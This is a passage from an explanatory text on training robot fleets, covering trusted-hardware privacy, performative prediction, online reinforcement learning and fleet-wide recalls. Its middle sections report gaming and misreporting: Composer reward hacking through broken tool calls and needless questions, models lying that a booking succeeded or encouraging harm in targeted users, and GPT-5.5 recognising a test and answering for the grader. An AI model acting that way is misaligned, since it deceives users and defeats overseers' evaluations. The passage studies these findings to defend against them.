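2. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it. Its part is then over.
3. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program. The key service releases the decryption keys only if attestation shows exactly the software that the policy names. One machine runs the program and hands out work to others after checking them in the same way.
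4. The program trains the model with clipping and noise. Because it has all the uploads in advance, it can use each of them equally often and as far apart as possible.
5. Only results that the program releases leave the hardware unencrypted, and auditors can read its code to confirm that it adds the promised noise.
6. The keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days, after which no program should be able to read the uploads.

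Restarting after a crash could undermine the fifth step. If Google could rerun a round, it would get the same result with different noise, and could average several reruns to remove the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release. In the paper's example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 can restart from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

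The table compares the new system with the older one, using a Japanese model for the number of phones and an English one for the other rows.

| | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available | 17.8 million, every phone that had uploaded |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget, $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Equivalent $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$ | about 8.3 | about 4.7 |

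Of the 27 million available phones that the older system missed, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million never finished one. The older system favoured phones that were often available, or available when few others were. Google tested the English models on 3.5 million phones each and found no difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

$\rho$ gives a better idea of the ordinary risk than $\varepsilon$ does. An $\varepsilon$ of 4.7 looks weak because $e^{4.7}$ is about 110, but that factor is a worst case that almost never arises. Suppose an attacker who knows everything else has to decide whether a particular phone's data was used, and both answers are equally likely. With bell-curve noise, the best possible attack is right 71% of the time at $\rho=0.641$ and 63% at 0.215, compared with 50% for guessing.

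The fleet could copy this design. Its robots would upload encrypted episodes, about 38 terabytes a day with the assumed fifty-fold compression, and would need no training hardware. But the largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, and the imagined policy has 300 times as many. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the trusted environment and faster links between the machines. Nobody, including the engineers, could watch an episode to label it or find out why a robot fell, so the labels would have to come from recipients, the robot's own sensors or another program in the trusted hardware.

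### What trusted hardware leaves to trust

The phone's owner no longer has to trust Google's administrators with the data, but does have to trust the chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that one of the two chip technologies Google uses relies on the manufacturer having left no back door and kept its keys safe, and on the machine's host not physically attacking it. In a cloud data centre, the host is usually the company whose software the chip is meant to keep out. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, and an observer may learn something from the timing of the program's work.

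Researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access to a machine can extract secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems. Their attack, called TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack can also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which a large policy would probably need. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

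Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of these chips using only software, without physical access to the machine. With that secret, an attacker who controls the server can forge an attestation for any firmware version, so a phone or robot could accept an attestation from a server that offers no protection. A careful system would refuse attestations from that generation, but it would still depend on someone finding the next flaw before an attacker did.

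Even when the hardware is sound, an operator might restart a program from an old saved state, so that it loses its record of which devices have already contributed or what noise it added. Google's key service guards against this. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes that a random group of devices check the hardware's record in each round. An operator who controls some of the devices can't ensure that those devices are chosen, and the chance of a false record passing can be as low as one in 100 million.

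These weaknesses justify adding other protections, but not going back to an ordinary server, whose administrators can read everything without an attack. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* makes its guarantees "subject to the correctness of" the hardware.

### People who own none of the machines

Google's privacy budgets apply to one device's contribution, so they protect a phone's owner better than they protect a bystander whom several robots record. If ten delivery robots film a receptionist every day, a guarantee for each robot does not limit what all ten together reveal about the receptionist.

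With bell-curve noise, $\rho$ grows with the square of the most that one person's data can change the result. If someone appears in the recordings of $k$ devices, that maximum is $k$ times larger and $\rho$ is $k^2$ times larger. For ten robots, the $\rho$ of 0.215 for Google's English model becomes 21.5, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 66. The best possible attack would then be right more than 99.9% of the time instead of 63%. This is again a limit, and a person in the background of ten recordings would usually affect the model far less, but the operator could no longer guarantee that. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives the equivalent rule for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, in which someone with $k$ records has $k$ times the $\varepsilon$ and a larger $\delta$.

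Ganesh and colleagues studied the same problem in email. If Alice writes to wish Bob a good recovery from surgery, her message reveals something about Bob, yet the usual method counts it as Alice's data. They instead attribute each message to everyone who sent or received it, then train only on a selection in which nobody appears more than a set number of times. Finding the largest such selection is computationally hard, but a simple method that adds messages one at a time did about as well as more elaborate versions of it in most of their tests.

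The approach fits robots badly for two reasons. First, a video doesn't list the people in it the way an email lists its recipients, so the operator would have to recognise faces to count how often each person appears. Many of those people would mind that more than the training. Ganesh and colleagues mention this difficulty with images in a footnote and leave it to others. Second, their selection favours examples that involve fewer people. A delivery fleet that selected episodes this way would drop many crowded scenes, where it most needs to learn how to behave.

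A fleet operator could avoid face recognition by treating each customer's site as one contributor. Clipping the combined update from a hospital's 30 robots would cover a receptionist who works only there, however many of them passed the desk. But if the 10,000 robots worked at 500 sites, the average would have 500 contributions instead of 10,000, and the same guarantee would add 20 times as much noise to it. It also wouldn't cover someone who visits several sites. Blurring faces on the robot before it stores anything has much smaller drawbacks and is worth doing, but clothing, gait and a regular place of work can still identify a person. Blurring may also hide where a pedestrian is looking, which a robot may need to see.

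### Consent and removal

In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues aim for more than letting phone owners opt out. They want people to be able to choose which kinds of training may use their data, or let an organisation they trust choose for them, and to withdraw access immediately or within a short time. These controls don't help bystanders. A hospital can agree to filming on its premises, but its visitors haven't signed anything, and a notice at the door gives them little choice if they need treatment.

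Someone who later learns they were recorded may ask the operator to remove them. The operator must first find the recordings they appear in, which again may require face recognition. If the operator holds the recordings, it can then delete them. In a system like Google's, the operator can't search the recordings, and they become unreadable only when the keys expire.

Removing the person's influence from the model is harder, because later training builds on it. In the earlier client drift example, two machines with different optima start from a weight of 0 and take one step per round, and after 100 rounds the shared weight is 7.5. If machine B's owner then withdraws and the coordinator subtracts everything B contributed, the weight falls to about −35.6, although training on A's data alone would have left it at 0. This happens because A's updates were partly offsetting B's, and they remain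 in the weight after B's are subtracted.

The sure way to remove what a system learned from a person's data is to go back to a version from before that data first arrived and retrain without it. This is possible only if the operator has kept that version and everyone else's data. If the robots have been meeting a receptionist since their first week, a single request from that person means repeating nearly all the training. An operator could save up requests and retrain once a quarter, but offline robots would keep running the old version until they reconnected.

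Differential privacy reduces the need to remove a person's data from a trained model, because it limits how much that data can affect the model in the first place. Some effect can remain, so it doesn't satisfy a person who wants their contribution removed entirely. The guarantee may also be too weak to rely on for people whom many robots have filmed.

Uncertainty about what the weights contain can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a trial in which two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider sent might hold sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the trial went no further. Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such methods, provided someone assesses the particular risks.

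### Hidden updates and poisoned ones

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most robust aggregation rules and checks against trusted data need. Hiding them can also help an attacker weaken privacy. In some systems, each device adds a small share of the privacy noise, and Takagi and Hasegawa point out that corrupted devices can omit their share, which weakens everyone else's protection.

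Clipping eases the conflict, since it limits how much an update can reveal and how much damage it can do. But each machine has to clip its own update before hiding it, and an attacker's machine won't. Cryptographers have designed proofs that show a hidden update is within the length limit and reveal nothing else about it. These would stop an attacker from sending −50 where honest machines send 1, but not from sending many small updates in the same harmful direction.

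The coordinator could also combine secure aggregation with bucketing. It would see only the total of the updates from each group of, say, 50 robots, and would take the median of those totals. With smaller groups, each bad update would spoil fewer good ones, but each robot's update would be less well hidden.

A program inside trusted hardware can examine every update or recording, apply whichever robust rule the operator prefers, and release only the noisy result. The privacy calculation has to account for the rule, because one contributor affects a median differently from a mean. Publishing a list of rejected robots would also reveal something about what they had recorded. Trusted hardware on the devices can help as well. Daly and colleagues describe an Intel system, OpenFL, in which the server checks what code each participant ran before accepting the update. This would catch a robot with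 altered training software, but not a customer who stages misleading scenes in front of a robot whose software is intact. If the recordings are sealed, engineers cannot inspect them for staged scenes either.

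## Checking what the system learns from a world it changes

A fleet's recordings can be misleading training data even if nobody stages a scene. If robots stop for everyone, people learn to walk in front of them, and the next version of the policy trains on recordings of many people doing so. If that version stops even more readily, still more people will step out. The fleet is then learning from behaviour it caused, but the recordings don't show that the robots caused it.

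Predictions that change what they predict are called *performative*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining on newer data. The paper works out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

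### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ for the data that the world produces while that model is in use. Retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous version produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same weights, so that it is the best model for the data it produces.

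Suppose a robot forecasts how many seconds people will take to clear a doorway, and its model is a single number, $\theta$. When the forecast is longer, the robot waits further back and people hurry less. They take $10+\varepsilon\theta$ seconds on average, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly they react to the forecast. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is the average, so each retraining sets $\theta_{t+1}=10+\varepsilon\theta_t$.

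| Version | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the forecasts settle at 20 seconds, the solution of $\theta=10+0.5\theta$. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, each retraining adds more than the last, and the forecast grows without limit. People would not take four minutes to clear a doorway, so their reaction would have to weaken at some point, but the fleet could be working very badly by then.

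Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the weights. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$, and its gradient must change by no more than $\beta$ per unit change in the weights or the data. In the doorway example $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the threshold is 1. Retraining can fail to converge if $\varepsilon$ reaches the threshold or the loss lacks either property.

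Fleet size probably affects $\varepsilon$. One robot hardly changes how people use a building, but 30 robots with the same policy may change it a lot. A policy that stabilized in a small trial could therefore become unstable when the whole fleet runs it.

Changing the model more slowly sometimes helps. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining that penalises large changes. Suppose $\theta$ is now the forecast number of people in a corridor, and people and robots are sent elsewhere when the forecast is higher, with $\varepsilon=-1.2$. Starting from 5, full retraining gives 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings keep growing. Moving only halfway each time gives 4.5, then 4.55, and the forecast soon settles. But when $\varepsilon=1.2$, half steps only slow the forecast's divergence, because every step still moves it in the wrong direction.

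The condition does not apply directly to a policy with 3 billion weights, because its loss has many dips and ridges. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on what the network predicts rather than on its weights, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a wide class of methods that update a model as data arrives. A more basic assumption, that using the same model twice produces the same data, also fails for a physical fleet because people get used to robots.

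### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A doorway forecast of 20 seconds is right on average, and retraining does not change it. But people take twice as long as they would if the robot expected to go straight through, a problem an engineer would miss by checking only the forecast's accuracy.

A stable model may not even be the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one choice of numbers, the stable model correctly forecasts a 64% chance of heads, and its average squared error is 0.230. A model that forecasts 75% has a lower error, 0.225, although the true chance is then only 67.5%. This model is overconfident, but its more extreme forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. In a fleet, training for accuracy alone could therefore favour policies that make people more predictable, for example by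 blocking all but one way through a lobby.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a worse case, in which retraining settles at the point with the highest loss. Suppose outcomes $z$ average $0.8\theta$ and the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta$. The best weight $\theta$ for any set of outcomes is their average, so each retraining shrinks $\theta$ by a fifth, toward 0. But once the outcomes have responded to the model, the average loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2-0.8\theta^2=-0.3\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. Retraining still moves toward 0 because it treats the latest data as fixed.

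### Cursor's five-hour loop

Software companies already run the whole loop within hours. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on whether people accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25%.

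The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected its results every 1.5 to 2 hours.

In March 2026, the company described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so they prefer to train the model on real use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens from people using the current version and turn those people's reactions into rewards. They use the rewards to adjust the model's weights, then test the new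 version for serious declines before releasing it.

In an *A/B test* of Composer 1.5, different users received different versions at the same time. Code from the improved version stayed in place 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and were reported without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure much the same reactions that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence than an independent measure of code quality would be.

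During training, Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing the work, known as *reward hacking*. One involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. The engineers had been discarding any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt carries no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, but they do not explain how they discovered the problem.

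In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user to clarify the request when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward function never penalized asking too many. The share of responses containing edits would have collapsed if the engineers had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

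A robot fleet could create the same incentives. In the 96-robot run, the system discarded unfinished episodes after a fault, which is sensible when a computer has crashed. But if the fleet trained on rewards and discarded every episode that ended in an emergency stop, a policy could gain by triggering the stop just before it dropped a parcel. A robot that was not penalized for calling a human operator could learn to call one at every difficult ramp.

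### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real use than in simulation but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

This is plausible when users want the result and can see whether they got it. A programmer who asked for code and received a broken command will notice. But both hacks succeeded for a time, so the reward was not capturing the users' dissatisfaction. The engineers discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code in real use, which was not part of the reward.

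The argument fails when users like the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's account, published in May 2025, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in an A/B test, where users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

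Users may also be unable to see the fault. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model with 8 billion weights on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they learned of the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

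The researchers then tested whether a small minority of users could cause harm in conversations resembling therapy. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a few gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when these few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged the habit only in them. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

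A fault that appears with only 2% of users is difficult to catch with averages because it can change an overall rate by at most two percentage points, even if it affects every one of them. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from that group.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It also improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They then tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

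These results show that a model can learn to treat people differently whenever it has information about who will rate it. They don't show how often real feedback has such effects, because all the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. Cursor plans to adapt Composer to particular organisations by training on their own users' reactions. If a delivery company adapted its driving policy to its customers in the same way, the policy could learn which sites report near misses and drive carefully only at those sites.

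The people whom delivery robots inconvenience, such as pedestrians forced off the pavement, are often not the people who rate the robots. The reward doesn't reflect these people's experience unless someone measures it.

### Learning to seek the reward itself

Engineers can fix a reward hack once they know about it, as Cursor did, but this is less reassuring if the model has learned a general strategy of working out what earns reward. Such a model behaves as intended whenever the *grader*, the program that scores its output, rewards the intended behaviour. Developers therefore cannot use its training score to tell it apart from a model that does what they want.

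To test whether a model seeks reward, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of it on invented documents that made opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that valued honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then got the same task, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what they had learned about the preferences.

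The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
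| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

This matters for repairs because a model that learns only that the grader now penalises broken tool calls may stop making them and look for something else the grader misses. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour could fail in this way, and that tests of behaviour could become less useful because the model might treat them as another grader. In one of their examples, a newer model, GPT-5.5, recognised the setup as a test and chose the answer it expected the test to favour.

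Varied training may encourage a system to learn the general strategy of reasoning about reward, rather than habits that earn reward without such reasoning. *Physics of RL* reaches this hypothesis with a toy mathematical model of when training should favour each.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among its tasks. With ten tasks, a habit that helps in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 tasks, it has ten. A strategy that helps in every task has 10,000 chances either way. In the toy model, enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like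 this one.

None of this work used robots. Højmark and colleagues studied language models that can reason about graders, but a policy that copies successful arm movements may have no internal representation of a grader. The risk is greater for robots that use a large language model to plan, especially if the fleet trains it on many kinds of work. Operators value varied experience because it makes a policy more robust, and I don't expect them to give it up for a risk that nobody has measured in a fleet. But the risk is a reason to keep checking a policy after its known hacks have been fixed.

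### Checks that do not depend on the reward

Composer's falling edit rate was useful because it was not the reward. A delivery fleet could track how often its robots call for help, abandon deliveries, avoid certain routes, brake hard or pass close to people. It should count every attempt, including those it discards from training, so that a policy cannot look better by causing its failures to be discarded. Engineers need these figures for each site and for the whole fleet, because a fault that affects 2% of sites barely changes the average. If they later add one of the measures to the reward, the policy may learn to game it too, so they need to keep other measures out of the reward.

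These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group that stays on an older version. Suppose deliveries succeed 95% of the time in autumn and 93% in December, after an update. If robots on the old version fell to 90%, the update probably helped and the weather probably caused the decline. Without that group, the update would look harmful. The operator should assign whole sites to each version at random, because if two versions share a corridor, people will react to both and the comparison will miss part of the effect.

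The comparison group also has to keep its version long enough to reveal gradual changes. A new version every five hours makes 144 versions in 30 days. Suppose each version asked for help slightly more often instead of finishing a delivery, so that completed deliveries fell by 1% each time. Comparing each version with the previous one might miss the change, but over the month completed deliveries would fall to 24% of their original level. Comparison with a group that had kept the first version would make this drop obvious.

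Robots on the old version also keep recording situations that the new policy avoids, such as steep ramps. However, sites that keep the old version miss out on improvements, and the operator should not withhold an urgent safety fix for the sake of a comparison. The operator can rotate which sites keep the old version, as long as each keeps it long enough for people's habits to settle.

Fixed test sets give every version of the system the same problems. Cursor runs such tests before each release. They can reveal that a policy can no longer handle a rare kind of door, even if no robot has encountered one that week. But a recording shows only what followed the original robot's movement, not what would have followed a different movement, so robots also need physical test courses or simulations. Engineers should add new cases as people's behaviour changes and keep the old ones to compare versions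 over time.

The last check limits what the robots may try. Reinforcement learning has to vary a model's actions to find better ones. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Tab, but a robot that tries passing closer to people could injure someone. At the rate of the phone-packaging task, the imagined fleet would make 1.2 million attempts a day. If the robots used a new movement in every attempt, and it had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone each time, the fleet would injure about one person a day.

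The fleet also cannot establish safety at that level by cautious trial and error. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million attempts without an injury. If the risk were exactly one in a million, that many attempts would injure about three people on average. Engineers can try risky movements first in simulation and on closed courses, then on a few supervised robots, but a small trial cannot rule out rare injuries.

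A safer arrangement is to set limits on speed, force and distance from people in separate software that training cannot change. The policy could still try either side of a corridor, or different speeds below the limit. But the fleet would never test whether it could safely pass closer to people, and some deliveries would take longer than necessary.

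## Releasing an update to the whole fleet

A small trial can miss a rare fault, and a full release then installs that fault on every robot. All the robots run the same policy, so they tend to make the same mistake under the same conditions. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which many machines fail together because they share a fault or something they depend on.

Suppose each of the 10,000 robots in the imagined fleet breaks down once in 1,000 days on average. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten robots fail each day, and the operator can employ a crew to fetch them. If one shared fault causes all the breakdowns, all 10,000 robots stop at once, about once in 1,000 days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so the operator can't use it to predict a fleet-wide failure. Spare robots wouldn't help in the second case, because they run the same policy.

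Sharing one model also lets one repair reach every machine. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed and kept going. Waymo responded that day by restricting where and in what weather all 3,791 of its driverless cars could drive, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

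### One fault in 3,871 cars

Waymo's next recall shows both effects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, because they either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo estimated that all of them had the fault, although the filing lists only 13 entries into closed zones, among "other events". Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, where the cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where cars drove between the cones.

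Twelve of the 13 entries therefore happened on two days, which is typical of a common cause. Every car had the fault all along, but it appeared only when several of them reached the same roadworks.

The filing does not link the fault to anything the cars had learned from one another. A hand-written rule or an outdated map can cause the same kind of fault across a whole fleet. The recall is therefore evidence about shared software, which any fleet has whether or not it learns.

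Waymo owns all the cars and updates them remotely, so none had to go back to a workshop. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrects an earlier version, which reported that Waymo was taking the cars off the road. The table compares this recall with the one for flooding and an earlier one, from December 2025, for cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon.

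| Fault | First event listed | Limits on where the cars drove | New software installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | From April, and again from May | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development in May |

Waymo could restrict the cars within hours because the restrictions needed only new maps and weather rules. New software took weeks to write and nearly two more weeks to install. During that time some cars still had a fault the company knew about, and police issued the last of 12 school-bus citations on 14 November, three days before the installation finished. An operator that finds a dangerous fault should therefore restrict the whole fleet at once and release the repair in stages.

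Reaching every car did not ensure that the repairs worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator began examining the school-bus fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo installed it.

The freeway problem also came back. Waymo began reopening freeway rides to the public on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

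California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy and that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. The autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in spring. Either way, a repair needs as much testing as any other update, and pressure to release it quickly makes that testing harder.

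### When the cars share something other than software

Machines can also fail together because they depend on the same people, servers or network. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that replies came late and some cars held up traffic.

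Staff who can handle requests spread across an ordinary day can fall behind when many arrive at once. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots in the imagined fleet asks for help once a day and each request takes two minutes. That is 20,000 minutes of work, enough to fill an eight-hour day for 42 people, so a staff of 60 can keep up if the requests are spread out. But if a power cut makes 2,000 robots in one city ask at once, those 60 people need 67 minutes to answer them all, even if the other 8,000 robots need nothing.

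A power cut can also break the connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage disabled mobile networks, and warned about the problems stalled robotaxis might cause after an earthquake or a fire. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the cars were blocking one another. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

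Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then began updating the software in every car to account for regional power cuts. The software had contributed to the problem because it determines how often a car requests help, so changing it was part of the remedy.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 is harder to classify. More than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu froze at once, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Smy, a journalist at CarExpert, puts Baidu's fleet in the city at about 1,000, so roughly a tenth of it stopped. According to Caixin Global (2026), police reported no injuries and blamed a suspected system failure. That could mean a bad update, a failed server or a lost connection, and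 each would need a different remedy.

The stoppage also affected other companies. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the authorities suspended new licences and stopped firms from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets.

### Testing before any robot moves differently

A new version should first be tested on recorded scenes and in simulations, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. The school-bus fault shows why these *offline tests* must run the complete system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. In a car waiting behind a school bus, the new predictions could trigger an existing feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses, and the car would drive on. The feature had not caused this before the release.

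A test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement. The fault appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old feature, in a situation the engineers may not have been trying to change. The imagined fleet's test set should therefore include many scenes an update is not meant to affect, and engineers should look for any where the new version acts differently.

Simulation also shows what happens after the robot acts. If a new version crosses a simulated road 3,000 times without a collision, its collision rate there is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad version, but a fleet that crossed a million real roads a day with a 0.1% collision rate would still have 1,000 collisions a day.

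The new version can then run in *shadow mode* on working robots. It receives the live camera images and computes what it would do, but the current policy still controls the motors. This exposes the new version to real weather, worn cameras and odd objects without the risk of letting it move the robot. Shadow mode takes another 6 gigabytes of memory and about twice the computing power, so some robots may run it only at reduced speed or not at all.

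Engineers then review the moments when the two versions disagree. If this happens once every ten hours on each robot, the whole fleet produces 8,000 disagreements a day, which would take 133 hours to review at a minute each. A sample of a hundred robots produces 80, which one person can review in 80 minutes. The sample should include robots from every climate and type of site.

Shadow mode, like a recorded scene, can't show what would have happened if the new version's choices had been carried out. So hours in shadow mode don't count as hours of safe operation, and at some point the new version has to control real robots.

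### How long a trial has to last

A *staged release* gives the new version to a small part of the fleet first and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. How much this proves depends on how many hours the robots work. If serious failures occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

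$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

For a limit of one serious failure per 100,000 hours, $T$ is about 300,000 hours without a failure.

| Share of the fleet on the new version | Robot-hours a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 375 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 80,000 | 3.75 |

A single serious failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 59 days with 10% of the fleet. The operator would probably stop the release after the failure anyway, to find out what happened.

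These times are hard to reconcile with frequent updates. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 1% of the fleet would complete 500 hours on each version. If no serious failures occurred, the operator could conclude only that they were rarer than one in 167 hours. Running each version on every robot for the full five hours would lower that limit to one in about 16,700 hours, but it would also expose the whole fleet to the version being tested.

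Most updates change little, so an operator might want to add up the hours from successive versions. That is reasonable if the changes cannot affect safety, for example because separate software enforces the limits on speed and distance, but risky otherwise. Waymo's cars had been driving for years before the August 2025 release, but those hours would not have revealed a fault that first appeared with that release.

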